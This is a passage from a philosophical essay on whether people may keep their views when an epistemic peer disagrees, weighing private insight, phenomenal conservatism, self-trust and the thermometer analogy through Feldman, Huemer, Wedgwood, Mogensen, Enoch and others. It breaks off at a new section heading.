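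Bögner and colleagues suggest that the second option needn't be so bad. Scientists can rationally pursue the truth even when the available data don't decide between two theories, as long as some possible data could. That is reassuring about a scientific question on which new data keep arriving, but less so about free will, which philosophers have been arguing over since antiquity.

### Claiming insight on a single question

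The coincidence objection applies to people who claim an insight in every dispute, so someone could avoid it by claiming an insight in only one. Whitaker suggests a similar restriction, that you may appeal to private evidence only if it still really seems to you that you are right after you and your opponent have done everything you can to share and consider each other's evidence. He suspects that philosophers rarely spend years debating a question with one opponent, so few disputes would qualify. Van Inwagen's dispute with Lewis over free will may be one that does.

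Whitaker isn't wholly satisfied with his own suggestion. Even if you make the claim only once, it seems out of place when you regard the other person as your intellectual equal, and he thinks the real reason van Inwagen hesitates is that his opponent was Lewis. The disputes that pass Whitaker's test are also the ones in which the opponent has listened most carefully, so it is hardest there to claim that she has missed something.

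On the numbers used earlier, the objection doesn't apply to someone who claims an insight only once. If one side has the insight and each side is equally likely to have it, the chance that you have it is one in two, so it would be no surprise if you did. But a coin landing heads is no surprise either, and that gives nobody a reason to bet on heads beforehand. A person who claims one insight still needs some positive reason to think that it is hers.

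She also has to say why she claims an insight on this question and not on others. Suppose she has twenty long-running disputes with people she respects, and in each her own view strikes her as obviously right. If she claims an insight in one but accepts that she may well be mistaken in the other nineteen, she has admitted that an impression of that strength isn't enough, so she can't rely on such an impression in the remaining dispute. If she chose the question because it matters most to her, or because giving way would be embarrassing, her reasons have nothing to do with whether her view is true.

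Her position is stronger if the impression is unlike any she has in the other disputes. She then has a reason to single out this question, and she could have said in advance that only an impression of that kind would count. How strongly the impression supports her view depends on how often such impressions turn out to be right and on whether her opponent has one too.

Limiting the claim to one question also does not reduce the number of people who are wrong. Suppose a thousand people are divided into pairs of equals, and the two people in each pair claim insights into opposite views. Each person claims only one insight, so none has claimed an implausible run of luck, but exactly five hundred are mistaken.

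## When both sides have private evidence

Each of those thousand people can find out that her opponent also claims an insight. Feldman argues in *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007) that once she knows this, her own insight no longer entitles her to her belief.

Feldman had co-taught a course on rationality and religion to students of many faiths and none, who got on well and liked to say that reasonable people can disagree. He wanted to know whether that could be true of them. They had heard one another's arguments, so a theist and an atheist in the class had nearly the same evidence. Feldman accepts the Uniqueness Thesis, so he thinks they couldn't both be reasonable if their evidence were exactly the same. The students could answer that each of them also had evidence she couldn't share, such as a religious experience or just a clear sense that the arguments, taken together, favoured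 her side.

Feldman is willing to count such things as evidence. His objection goes as follows:

1. Each side has private evidence for its own view.
2. Each side knows, or can easily learn, that the other has private evidence too.
3. Each knows that the other's private evidence has force, since evidence that there is evidence for a claim is itself evidence for the claim.
4. Neither has any reason to think that her own insight, and not the other's, is the accurate one.
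5. So anyone who keeps her belief is favouring an insight merely because it occurred in her own head, and both sides should suspend judgement.

### The dean and the detectives

In Feldman's main example, you and I are standing at a window that looks out on a university quad. We think our eyesight is about equally good, and each of us knows that the other is honest. I seem to see the dean standing in the middle of the quad, which wouldn't be unusual, and you seem to see nobody there. Until one of us speaks, both of our beliefs are reasonable. Then I mention the dean, and we realise that either I am seeing things or you are missing something, but neither of us has any idea which. Feldman thinks we should both suspend judgement. I couldn't settle the matter by saying that your eyes must be at fault because the dean looks so real to me.

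Feldman thinks the theist and the atheist are in the same position. Each has an insight and knows that the other has a contrary one. If the theist keeps her belief anyway, her reason amounts to "because, gosh darn it, my insight supports P". Gideon Rosen holds that if a claim still seems obvious after such an encounter, we have some reason to believe it, but Feldman sees this as mostly stubbornness.

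Feldman's other example is a crime that only one of two suspects, Lefty and Righty, can have committed. A detective who has equally strong evidence against each of them should suspend judgement, even if she found the evidence against Lefty first and reasonably concluded that he did it. Now suppose that one detective has the evidence against Lefty and another has the evidence against Righty. Each reasonably believes that her own suspect is guilty, and then learns that the other detective has evidence against the other suspect. Feldman says that if the evidence against each man is equally strong, both detectives should suspend judgement. It would be odd if one detective holding both files had to suspend judgement, while two detectives who knew about both files could each go on believing that a different man was guilty.

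The detectives also can't just call each other reasonable, as Feldman's students did. If the first detective thinks her colleague has good evidence against Righty, she is admitting that such evidence exists, and her own opinion has to take account of it.

### What the examples take for granted

Feldman has shown that if two people know their private evidence is equally good, and neither has any other reason to favour her own, it is arbitrary for either to do so. But he has built the equality into his examples. In the window example, we know that we have similar eyesight, and an optician could confirm it. Nobody has tested the theist's and the atheist's insights in that way.

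In the detective example, he first supposes that one detective has no reason to think the other's evidence inferior. Two sentences later he says she knows that the two bodies of evidence are equally good. Whitaker objects that having no reason to think the evidence inferior is different from knowing that it is equally good. If the colleague's evidence really is private, the detective can't examine it, so she has no more reason to call it equal than to call it inferior. She knows only that it was enough to persuade a competent colleague. Whitaker also notes that the detectives' evidence isn't private in the relevant sense, because they could swap files, whereas a theist and an atheist can't swap insights.

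Feldman thinks some disagreements aren't balanced. In his view, people who believe in astrology are simply unreasonable, and their opponents can ignore them. He limits his conclusion to a range of hard cases and admits he can't say exactly what sets them apart, though he suspects everyone's evidence in them is fairly weak to begin with. So a person with private evidence may be able to show that her own case isn't balanced, and she might try to do this in four ways.

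### An opponent who just doesn't see it

Suppose that when I mention the dean, you say only that you hadn't noticed him, not that the quad is empty. People with good eyesight overlook things much more often than they see things that aren't there, so I can stay nearly as confident as I was. How much confidence I should lose depends on how likely you were to notice him. If I was 95% sure, and trees block so much of your view that you would miss him seven times out of ten, my confidence should drop only to about 93%. If you had a clear view and looked carefully, it should drop much further.

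The same goes for an opponent who says that she doesn't have my insight. Her failure to see what I seem to see is some evidence that it isn't there, and the better placed she was to see it, the stronger that evidence is. This is awkward for van Inwagen, since few people were better placed than Lewis. It's also doubtful that overlooking something is the more common mistake with arguments, since people quite often seem to see that one thing follows from another when it doesn't.

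In long disputes, opponents tend to have contrary impressions. An atheist who has studied the arguments for God's existence usually has a clear sense that they fail, and on Feldman's account that sense is private evidence too. So a small concession is enough only if my opponent has no contrary impression and wasn't well placed to have mine.

### Insights that differ in strength or detail

Now suppose I can tell you that the dean is wearing a red scarf and talking to a gardener, while you took one quick look and thought the quad was empty. We can both tell that my evidence is better than yours. You should move further towards my view than I move towards yours, and we will probably both end up fairly confident that the dean is there. Feldman says something similar about any reason for thinking that one side is the better judge. The two sides can discuss it, and if it is good, both should accept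 it.

I can easily overrate this advantage when the evidence is an insight. I have my own insight but only your description of yours, and a description usually conveys less than the insight itself. Even if our insights were exactly alike, each of us would find our own stronger. A fairer comparison is between our two descriptions, as a third person would hear them. I also shouldn't count how sure I feel as a detail in my favor, because you can feel just as sure. If my description is still clearly better, I can make the smaller concession. To stand completely firm, I would need it to be so much better that your report gave me almost no information.

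### Reasons to think that one source misfires

If I know that you left your glasses at home, I can more or less ignore what you say about the quad and stand firm without violating Independence. Weaker reasons to doubt an opponent justify a much smaller adjustment. In *Disagreement: Idealized and Everyday*, Matheson imagines an opponent who has had a beer or has just finished teaching. I may give her opinion slightly less than equal weight, but I also have to take into account any beer I have drunk myself.

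Good reasons of this kind are scarce in religious and philosophical disputes. Feldman, who calls himself a complacent atheist, says that to defend his atheism he would have to be justified in accepting some theory that explains religious belief away, perhaps as the product of a deep psychological need. He is inclined to believe such a theory, but the more he thinks about it, the less able he feels to say so with confidence. Theists can reply that atheists, though generally intelligent, are blind to this one subject, but Independence doesn't allow them to infer this from the atheists' unbelief. To properly discount the other side's insight, either side would need to know something about where such insights come from, for instance that people have them just as often when they are wrong.

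### Not knowing how strong the other person's evidence is

The most common situation is probably that both sides have private evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who discover a disagreement usually have little evidence about whether the other person is their peer, superior or inferior on the question.

Whitaker thinks this ignorance favours standing firm. My own impression gives me some justification for my belief, while I have only your report of a contrary impression whose worth I can't assess. He allows that disagreement with a peer may give me other reasons to lower my confidence, but he thinks people with private evidence are usually justified in keeping their view. Some philosophers of religion argue similarly that if two sides share no standard for judging each other's claims, each may reasonably keep its view. *Incommensurability and Wide-Ranging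 Arguments for Steadfastness in Religious Disagreements* (2019) traces this argument to William Alston and calls it complacent.

That criticism applies to Whitaker's position too. If I don't know how strong your evidence is, I can't assume it is weak, but I can still estimate its strength. The detective with the evidence against Lefty knows that her colleague is careful and was persuaded by the evidence against Righty, so that evidence is probably about as strong as what usually persuades careful detectives. If her own evidence is better than what she had in nine out of ten of the past cases in which she thought she had found the culprit, it is probably better than her colleague's too, and she can reasonably lean towards Lefty. If it is only average, she has no such reason. If it is the thinnest she has ever relied on, she should expect her colleague's to be better and lean towards Righty.

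Her private evidence helps her here, because only she knows how good it is by her own standards. But her colleague can judge her own evidence in the same way, and if the colleague reports that her evidence against Righty is the best she has ever had, the detectives are equals again. So a person who doesn't know how strong her opponent's evidence is should make a concession about as large as the one she would owe an equal, unless her own evidence is exceptional.

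### People who aren't equals

A steadfast thinker might try to avoid the problem by pointing out that Feldman is writing about epistemic peers who have shared their evidence. King (2012), in *Disagreement: What's the Problem?*, argues that such peers are rare. He imagines that two philosophers would have to read the same books, attend the same conferences and spend the same amount of time thinking about free will to have the same arguments about it. So perhaps hardly anyone is in the kind of disagreement that calls for suspending judgement.

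King doesn't think this makes our beliefs safe. It is often unclear whether we have better evidence than our opponents, or respond to it better than they do. To the extent that it is unclear, he says, our beliefs are in doubt.

Matheson shows why inequality between opponents doesn't remove the problem. He begins with two ideally matched opponents, who should meet halfway, and then removes the similarities between them one at a time. In one example, two reliable thermometers are in the same room. The slightly more reliable one reads 80 and the other reads 74. You have more reason to trust the better thermometer, but you should be less confident that the temperature is 80 than if you had never seen the other. The second reading counts as evidence because that thermometer is reliable, and its reliability doesn't depend on whether the first is better.

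When two people disagree, how much each should concede depends on how unequal they are. Suppose that when you and I disagree and one of us is right, I am the one who is right 55% of the time. Strictly, we aren't peers, but I should still be only 55% confident when we disagree. To stay 90% confident, I would have to expect to be right nine times as often as you. So if I say that my insight means we were never peers, I still have to say how large an advantage it gives me.

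Matheson thinks that if your evidence is better than mine, I should give your opinion more weight than my own. An advantage over you counts only if it makes me more likely to be right about the question we disagree about. A physicist knows far more than a ten-year-old but may be no more likely to know where the nearest Starbucks is.

Matheson allows that nearly everyone has one advantage. I know what I believe by introspection, but I usually know what you believe only because you have told me. That typically gives me some reason to favour my own view, and he suggests that this may be what Lackey meant by personal information. Like the rest of what I know about my own mind, this advantage counts for little in a long dispute.

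Other people's opinions also count. If ten other people at the window see the dean, it matters much less that you don't. But ten people who are only repeating what I told them add very little, because, as Matheson says, opinions deserve more weight the more independent they are. Counting opinions seldom helps in religion or philosophy, where plenty of people on both sides report insights and many of them had the same teachers.

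### Favouring evidence because it is mine

Suppose a person has looked for advantages of all these kinds and found none. As far as she can tell, her opponent's insight is just as good as hers. To stand firm anyway, she has to argue that she should give her own insight more weight simply because it is hers.

Christensen has an example against this too, which Whitaker describes. My friend and I check the time on watches of the same make and age, with equally good records, and they differ by about ten minutes. I shouldn't trust my watch over my friend's just because it is on my wrist. Whitaker replies that I can look at both watches from the outside but can't step outside my own mind to compare it with someone else's. That's true, but if I can't compare our minds, I can't say that mine is better.

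The steadfast thinker therefore needs a reason to treat her own insight differently from someone else's equally good insight. She might say that an insight gives the person who has it a direct reason for belief, while anyone who only hears about it has to rely on an estimate of that person's trustworthiness. Or she might say that she has to trust her own mind before she can estimate anyone's trustworthiness, so she can't treat her mind as just another instrument, like a watch. If either argument works, her opponent can use it too, and both may stand firm.

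## Intuitions and seemings as evidence for the person who has them

The idea that an insight gives its owner a direct reason for belief belongs to a more general theory called phenomenal conservatism. The philosopher Michael Huemer sets it out in *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism* (2005). On this view, if something seems true to you, you have some justification for believing it, and you keep that justification unless you acquire a reason to doubt it.

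A seeming differs from a belief, since someone can say without contradiction that an arch seems taller than it is wide but that she doesn't think it is. Some seemings come from the senses, some from memory and some from thinking. An example of the last kind is that it seems to us that nothing can be completely red and completely blue at the same time, which we didn't discover by inspecting coloured objects. Huemer reserves "intuition" for a seeming that results from thinking about a claim and doesn't depend on inference from other beliefs. Most people have the intuition that enjoyment is better than suffering. He thinks nobody has an intuition that abortion is wrong, because even when it seems wrong to people, the seeming depends on their other beliefs.

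Many disputes are therefore about what the evidence supports rather than direct clashes of intuition. Two people who have read the same arguments about God may differ mainly over what those arguments together support. Whitaker calls the impression that some evidence supports a conclusion an "evidential seeming", and he thinks it gives a person some justification in much the same way as a visual impression does.

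Huemer's main argument for phenomenal conservatism is that nobody can do without it. If you needed a positive reason to trust appearances before relying on any of them, you could never begin, because finding that reason by looking, remembering or reasoning would already mean relying on appearances. This is a good argument that we must take some appearances on trust, but it doesn't show that every kind still deserves the same trust once we have compared them. People agree more in their visual impressions of a room, for example, than in their intuitions about free will.

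If phenomenal conservatism is true, discussion cannot remove every difference in evidence between me and my opponent. After we have told each other everything we can, the disputed claim still seems true to me and false to her. I have my own seeming but have only heard about hers. Philosophers who defend standing firm disagree about why this should matter.

### Claims that still seem obvious after the argument

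Gideon Rosen thinks that rational people can review the same evidence carefully and still disagree. His examples, in a passage that Feldman quotes, are juries that divide in a difficult case and palaeontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. So meeting a dissenter doesn't prove that I have been unreasonable, and Rosen gives some weight to a claim if it still seems obvious after the disagreement.

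Feldman's charge of stubbornness seems too quick, because the fact that an impression persists can be evidence. Whether it is depends on how likely the impression was to fade if the claim was false. Suppose a proof looks valid to me and a colleague says that the third line doesn't follow. Bad steps often stop looking good when someone questions them. If I look again and the line still seems to follow, that counts a little in my favor.

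Other impressions persist whether or not they are true. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other doors to show that it isn't there, and offers the contestant the chance to switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, but it seems obvious to most people that switching makes no difference, and it often still seems obvious after they hear a correct explanation. Someone's report that her impression survived the explanation is therefore almost no evidence about whether it is right.

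Long philosophical disputes look more like the Monty Hall problem than like the proof, because impressions rarely fade on either side even though one side must be wrong. Whitaker calls this a problem of parity: in a prolonged disagreement with an acknowledged peer, each person may know that things would seem exactly the same to her if she were mistaken. To the extent that she knows this, the persistence of her impression doesn't support her view.

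Alvin Plantinga, an American philosopher of religion, has a different argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. He has in mind a sense of "justified" in which a person is justified if she does the best she can. We are fallible, so every response to a disagreement, including giving way, carries some risk of error. He argues that if the claim still seems true to me, I can do no better than believe it.

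This may well show that nobody should blame me. But a drugged doctor isn't to blame if the dose she has just worked out seems correct to her, and she still has to have it checked. Every option is risky, but that doesn't make them equally risky.

The Müller-Lyer illusion is the usual counterexample. Arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make one look longer, even after you have measured both. You would then be unreasonable to go on believing that it is longer, so a seeming can persist after you have lost the justification it once gave you.

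Phenomenal conservatives already accept this. Huemer uses the same illusion to explain how appearances correct each other. When you hold a ruler against the lines, each appears to be two inches long, and the measurement seems to you more clearly accurate than your first glance. The illusion is therefore a problem only for someone who thinks persistence is enough.

An opponent of equal ability is less like a ruler than like someone whose eyesight is as good as mine, who also has no ruler, and who says that the other line is longer. I know that measuring lines is more accurate than looking at them, but I have no similar reason to think that her judgement is better than mine. Her disagreement should therefore leave me undecided, whereas measuring the lines should make me sure that my first impression was wrong.

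The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a case in which I discover that 10,000 people, all my peers or superiors on the question, reject something that still seems true to me when I think about it. Standing firm would then be neither reasonable nor the best I could do. I find this convincing, and it counts against Plantinga's argument as it stands, which would allow me to hold out against any number of people.

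If 10,000 people judge a question separately and all reach the same answer, their agreement is very unlikely to be a coincidence. It is a reason to think they are responding to something, even if I had no view beforehand about whether any one of them was reliable. One person who disagrees with me can't provide that kind of evidence.

People who share an intuition may be responding to a shared bias. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant published the correct answer to the Monty Hall problem in 1990, about 10,000 readers wrote to her. Most said she was wrong, and many had doctorates. She was right to stand firm because she had an argument that she could publish and that anyone could test with three playing cards. If she had relied only on its seeming to her that switching doors wins two-thirds of the time, she should have given way.

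### Why my own experience might come first

Huemer's defence of standing firm depends on whose impression it is, not on whether the impression survives. He set it out in *Epistemological Egoism and Agent-Centered Norms* (2011) and has since published a shortened version. Agent-centered norms are rules that tell a person to treat her own case differently from an otherwise identical case involving someone else. Ethics has many such rules. For example, most people think it wrong to kill an innocent person even to stop two other people from each killing one. On that view, I must care more about not killing anyone myself than about how many killings there are.

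Huemer asks whether there are similar rules about evidence. On the agent-neutral view, knowing for certain that you have an intuition gives me as much justification for a claim as having the intuition myself would. On the agent-centred view, your intuition sometimes gives me less justification, or none. He stipulates that I don't suspect you of lying and have no more reason to doubt your reliability than my own, so that personal information plays no part.

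Huemer thinks the agent-centred view is correct at the most basic level. As he puts it, "You start by trusting yourself; others have to earn your trust." On his view, my only ultimate source of justification is how things appear to me. If I learn only that something seems true to you, I don't yet have a reason to believe it. I get one only when I add what I know about people like you. I can believe someone who seems to see a squirrel because I have learned from my own experience that such people are nearly always looking at one. I can't test my own appearances in the same way, because I would have to rely on other appearances of mine.

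An obvious objection is that believing my own intuitions over other people's treats me as special. Huemer considers a reply modelled on ethical egoism. An egoist thinks each person should serve his own interests, not that everyone should serve hers, and in the same way each of us could believe his own intuitions. But Huemer sees that the parallel is imperfect. An egoist can say that my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but nobody can sensibly say that free will exists for me and doesn't exist for you. If I believe my own intuition in every dispute, I am in effect claiming to be the most reliable person in the world.

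Huemer's view does allow two people to disagree when each knows all the other's evidence and knows that the other is justified, if neither has any reason to think the other reliable. He wonders whether disagreements over philosophical intuitions are like this, but he doubts that such cases are common. He thinks that we usually have good reason to trust other people's judgement, and that we refuse because we are attached to our own opinions. In practice, he says, people should mostly behave as if the agent-neutral view were true. In *Moral Knowledge* he also says that widespread disagreement counts against an intuition.

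Huemer's theory is less useful to a steadfast thinker than it first appears. It lets me stand firm when a stranger I know nothing about disagrees with me. It doesn't help van Inwagen in the same way, because he knew a great deal about David Lewis, and all of it suggested that Lewis deserved his trust.

### Having an intuition and knowing that someone else has one

Ralph Wedgwood's *The Moral Evil Demons* (2010) defends the asymmetry between my intuitions and yours. Wedgwood thinks that I may form moral beliefs directly on the basis of my current intuitions, without any independent reason to think them reliable. I can't do this with your intuitions, because I don't have them. I can only form a belief about what you intuit and reason from there. So nobody can require me to trust your intuitions in the way I trust my own. This defense doesn't rely on the claim that my intuitions matter because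 they are mine. Michael Bergmann similarly remarks that, even when people have shared everything they can, telling someone about an apparent insight isn't the same as giving it to her. Wedgwood's paper is the main target of Andreas Mogensen's *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters*.

Wedgwood's view answers Feldman's complaint that it is arbitrary to favour an insight because it occurred in my own head. For Wedgwood, the important difference is between having an intuition and having evidence that an intuition exists. If I could somehow base a belief directly on your intuition, I would be just as justified as when I base one on my own.

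It is less clear why that difference should affect how much weight an intuition deserves. Suppose I read the thermometer on my wall, and you phone from the next room to tell me the reading on yours. I learn my reading more directly, and I should allow for the chance that I misheard you or that you are joking. Once I am sure of your reading, I have no further reason to prefer mine. Wedgwood could reply that the comparison fails because I need background beliefs to learn anything from either thermometer, while an intuition justifies a belief on its own.

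Mogensen therefore tests the idea with a case in which both conflicting intuitions belong to the same person. Suppose I am reading about the Loop Case, a trolley problem in which I can turn a runaway trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back towards them. Only the body of one person on the loop would stop it. I consider the case carefully, and it seems to me that turning the trolley is permissible. I go out for a cigarette and stop thinking about it. When I come back and read the description just as carefully, turning the trolley seems impermissible, though I remember having the opposite intuition a few minutes ago.

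I have only one of these intuitions now. I know about the other through memory, much as I know about yours through your report. On Wedgwood's view, then, I may go with my present intuition unless I have independent evidence that the earlier one was reliable. Mogensen thinks I clearly should suspend judgement.

A defender of Wedgwood might say that the flip shows my intuitions to be unreliable, since at most one of the two can be right. Mogensen replies that at most one of us can also be right when your intuition conflicts with mine, so a defender who makes this point concedes that disagreement matters. He adds that if the flip discredited my way of judging trolley cases, I should doubt all my intuitions about trolleys, but I need to doubt only the one about the loop.

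One could also say that I do have independent evidence, because everyone knows that their own judgement a few minutes ago was about as good as it is now. Mogensen sees no sign that our verdict depends on adding this detail. I'm less sure, because the detail is so hard to leave out. An ordinary person who goes out for a cigarette has excellent reason to think that her ethical judgement is as good when she comes back as it was when she left.

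Wedgwood imagines learning that he will one day find it admirable for the police to torture suspects. He thinks he could reasonably conclude that his moral sense is going to deteriorate. Mogensen agrees but gives a different explanation, borrowed from Christensen's treatment of extreme disagreements. Wedgwood knows a good deal about his present state of mind and nothing about what will happen to him in between, so he can suspect that something will go wrong. In the Loop Case, by contrast, I know that all I did in between was smoke a cigarette.

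Someone could accept that my past and future intuitions count but say that this is only because they are mine, so yours still don't. Mogensen answers with a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. I am dying, and surgeons will transplant half of my brain into another body. The person who wakes up will remember my life and have the intuition that turning the trolley in the Loop Case is permissible. The surgeons may also transplant the other half into a second body. Many philosophers think that I survive if only one such person wakes up but not if two do, because two people can't both be me. Mogensen finds it bizarre that, if only my own intuitions counted, the success of the second operation would take away my reason to trust the intuition of the person who received the first half.

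On the fallback view that I should trust people to the extent that their minds are connected with mine, whether or not they are me, I could gain a reason to believe a speaker by first believing her often enough for no reason. This is because I create a slight connection of that kind whenever I believe what someone tells me.

Mogensen concludes that if I know you have a moral intuition, I have as much initial justification for believing it as if the intuition were my own. On his view, when our basic moral intuitions clash and neither of us has any other grounds for belief, we should both suspend judgement. He makes no claim about other subjects. Like many arguments about personal identity, his depends on verdicts about strange cases, and it won't persuade a steadfast thinker who doesn't share those verdicts.

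### My opponent's reliability also seems true to me

Conciliationists can give a simpler reply without settling any of this. The disputed claim seems true to me, but it also seems true that my opponent is as good a judge as I am and that she disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these further seemings give me a reason to doubt the first one, and on phenomenal conservatism, such a reason can take away my justification.

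Huemer's rule that when appearances conflict, we hold on to whatever seems more strongly true doesn't give a steadfast thinker a reason to keep a disputed claim and think less of her opponent. Even if the claim is more obvious to me than my opponent's reliability, the two don't conflict, because an excellent judge can be mistaken this time. I need to know how often each of us is wrong about things that seem this obvious to us. Obviousness helps when hardly anyone makes mistakes of the kind in question, as with the $450 share, but not when two careful people find opposite things obvious.

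A better answer depends on why she seems reliable to me. In the restaurant case, I can judge her by years of bills on which someone eventually found the right total. Nobody ever settles fundamental moral questions that way, so I think of her as a good judge of morality largely because she has agreed with me about it. When she stops agreeing, I have less reason to think so. Mogensen accepts this, although he wants to defend concession. He thinks that as long as other people have to earn my trust by agreeing with me, I can treat each disagreement as a reason to trust them less.

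Mogensen points out that even a good general record might not give me reason to trust your intuition on a particular question. Suppose we agree about everything in ethics except whether consensual incest is wrong, and each of us has an intuition about it but no argument. I could say that this question has turned out to be unlike the others, because two people who agree about everything else cannot resolve it, so your record elsewhere isn't evidence of whether you are right here. He thinks conciliationists can block this kind of argument only by showing that I should trust your intuitions as much as mine from the start.

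I think he concedes too much to the person who marks others by her own answers. Suppose you and I have compared our views on 100 moral questions and agreed on 95. If I count you wrong on the other five, your record is 95% and mine is 100%, which I know is false because I make mistakes too. If I assume instead that we were right whenever we agreed and equally likely to be right on the other five, we both have a record of about 97.5%. I trust you because we agreed so often, but I can't tell from that agreement which of us got the five wrong.

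If the question of incest is so unlike others that your success elsewhere doesn't show that you are right about it, my own success elsewhere doesn't support my view either. I am left with my intuition and no evidence of how reliable it is. To prefer it to yours, I have to use my own judgement to assess us both. I would need a right to trust my own mind that you lack until I grant it to you.

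## Trusting oneself and refusing to be treated as an instrument

The usual argument against a right to trust oneself over an equal uses thermometers. Suppose yours reads 75 and mine reads 72, and we know that the two are equally reliable. I can't go on believing that the room is at 72 degrees just because that reading came from my thermometer. Nor can I conclude that yours is broken only because it differs from mine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how the argument extends to people. A person also takes in information and produces verdicts, so when someone as reliable as I am reaches a different verdict, I should treat our verdicts as I would the two readings.

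Kelly rejects the equal weight view, but he finds it obvious that we should give equal weight to two equally reliable thermometers that disagree. He notes that this holds only insofar as the two readings are all the evidence we have about the temperature. Two jurors who disagree about a defendant have everything they heard in court as well as each other's opinions.

### When people are like thermometers

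White (2009), in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, says that I treat you as a thermometer when I use your beliefs as more or less reliable indicators of the facts, as I do when I ask a stranger the way to the station. He asks whether I should treat myself the same way, looking at your beliefs and mine as a third party would. If I should, it seems I can't trust my convictions over yours unless I already had reason to think I was more likely to be right. White uses probability to suggest that our situation may not be as bad as it seems.

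Suppose a thermostat has only two settings, 72 and 75, and each of our thermometers shows the right one 90% of the time. Mine reads 72 and yours reads 75. The chance of getting these two readings is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, if the room is at 72, and it is also 9% if the room is at 75. The readings cancel out, so we should go back to whatever we had reason to believe before we looked. If the caretaker chooses 72 on four days out of five, we should both be 80% confident that the room is at 72. So when equally reliable instruments disagree, we shouldn't always give their readings equal credence.

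The calculation doesn't favour me, though, because you know the caretaker's habits as well as I do. If your thermometer had read 72, I would have had to side with it. In a dispute about free will, it is hard to find background knowledge comparable to what we know about the caretaker. I could say that the arguments favour my view, but I can tell what they favour only by judging them, and you dispute my judgement. If I counted that judgement again as background knowledge, I would be like someone who sees 72 on his thermometer, decides that the room was probably at 72 all along, and then cites the thermometer as confirmation.

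The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes one approach on which a person should aim to be calibrated, as a measuring instrument should, by matching her confidence to her expected reliability. If she is right about 80% of the time on some kind of question, she should be about 80% confident in her answers to such questions.

This is good advice for most purposes, but average reliability can mislead. Suppose a doctor is right 90% of the time, with sick and healthy patients alike, about a disease that one patient in a hundred has. Of every 1,000 patients, she will correctly diagnose nine of the ten who have it and wrongly diagnose 99 of the 990 who don't. Only about one in twelve of the people she diagnoses is ill, so she shouldn't be 90% confident of a diagnosis. Unlike a thermometer, a sensible doctor allows for the rarity of the disease before she makes up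 her mind, so I have to know what she has already taken into account to use her conclusion as a reading. Schoenfield (2015), in *A Dilemma for Calibrationism*, argues that both ways of spelling out the demand for calibration run into difficulty.

### Looking at my own mind from outside

Perhaps I can't treat my own judgement as an instrument at all. When I wonder whether free will exists, I think about the arguments for and against it. I don't normally think about the fact that I find some of them convincing. Some philosophers hold that treating my own reasoning as one more piece of evidence would alienate me from it.

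Treating oneself as an instrument is odd, but people manage it with particular abilities. A pilot flying through cloud can feel that the plane is level when it is banking steeply, because the inner ear is easy to fool. Pilots learn to ignore the feeling and believe the dials. They treat their sense of balance as a faulty instrument by trusting their eyes and their training.

She couldn't treat all her abilities as instruments at once, because she would have none left to assess them with. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* makes the related argument that treating our reasoning like any other instrument can't coherently handle cases in which we are rationally uncertain about what rationality requires.

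The American philosopher Richard Foley argues, like Huemer, that I can't check all my faculties without relying on some of them, and he bases his defence of self-trust on this limit. He concludes that trusting myself to some extent without proof isn't a failure of rationality, even when someone disagrees with me. In a 2001 passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he writes, "I am entitled to make what I can of the conflict". He thinks he may use the faculties, procedures and opinions he has confidence in, even if they are the ones other people are challenging.

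Faculties and opinions seem to deserve different treatment. Suppose I think free will is incompatible with determinism, and you disagree. I can't think about your objection without using my reason, but I can think about it without assuming that my view is right. Foley's argument shows that I have to trust something, but not that I have to trust the opinion you dispute.

Barker (2020), in *Principles of Disagreement, the Practical Case for Epistemic Self-Trust*, argues that principles requiring people to revise their beliefs in the face of disagreement all forbid them to keep relying on the practices by which they reached the disputed belief. He describes one kind of self-trust as optimism about those same practices, so it is in tension with the principles. This tension matters little when two people disagree about how to split a restaurant bill, because each can set aside one piece of mental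 arithmetic and use a calculator. It matters more in philosophy, because a philosopher who has to set aside her way of weighing arguments has very little to replace it with.

### Marking a peer down for being wrong

In *Not Just a Truthometer*, Enoch (2010) uses "truthometer" to mean a mere device with a certain probability of tracking the truth. He thinks the equal weight view gets most of its appeal from the idea that people are truthometers. In his view, we neither can nor should think of ourselves that way.

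His argument concerns how I judge other people's reliability, and he doesn't conclude that my opinion counts for more because it is mine. Much of my evidence about a friend's reliability is her track record, which I can assess only by my own view of what is true. I give her credit when she believes what I take to be true, so if she now believes something I take to be false, that looks to me like another mistake. I hold the belief against her because it is false, not because it differs from mine, even though I discover both at the same moment.

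This is a better reason than self-preference, but it is weaker than it seems. Suppose she and I each got 90 right out of 100 earlier questions that other people have since settled. If I add the present question and mark her wrong, her record is 90 out of 101 and mine is 91 out of 101. Going by those records, I would be about 53% likely to be right when we disagree. I may be far surer of my view than that, but only because of my arguments for it, which have nothing to do with her record. I can mark her down only after I have decided which of us is right, so marking her down can't help me decide.

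Enoch is more convincing about how we form opinions of people over time. If a stranger at a party tells me that the moon landings were faked and that the Great Wall is in Japan, I will take his views on free will less seriously. I am right to judge him by my own beliefs, because I settled those other questions independently of the one about free will.

Enoch argues that how I should respond to a peer who disagrees depends on whether my background beliefs were justified, including my beliefs about what to think if various things turned out to be true. He thinks peer disagreement is less special than philosophers have supposed, and he doubts that anyone can offer much of a general theory about it.

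Schafer (2015), in *How Common is Peer Disagreement?*, shifts attention to the same background beliefs. He defends what he calls the Rational Symmetry View, which he derives from an account of when we may believe what others tell us. If he is right, much of the argument is really about whom to count as a peer, not how to treat peers. Other writers read him as arguing that we should count people as peers less often than philosophers generally assume.

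Self-trust has a more plausible role in questioning whether the other person is my equal. I may have rated a colleague as my equal on free will out of politeness, or because she is good at logic. When we disagree, I can ask whether I had good grounds for that rating, but I should ask the same about my rating of myself. Machuca (2024), who is sympathetic to scepticism, argues that in real disputes we have limited or inaccurate information about our own standing as well as our opponents'. He concludes that self-trust can rarely break the symmetry.

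### Self-trust as something good in itself

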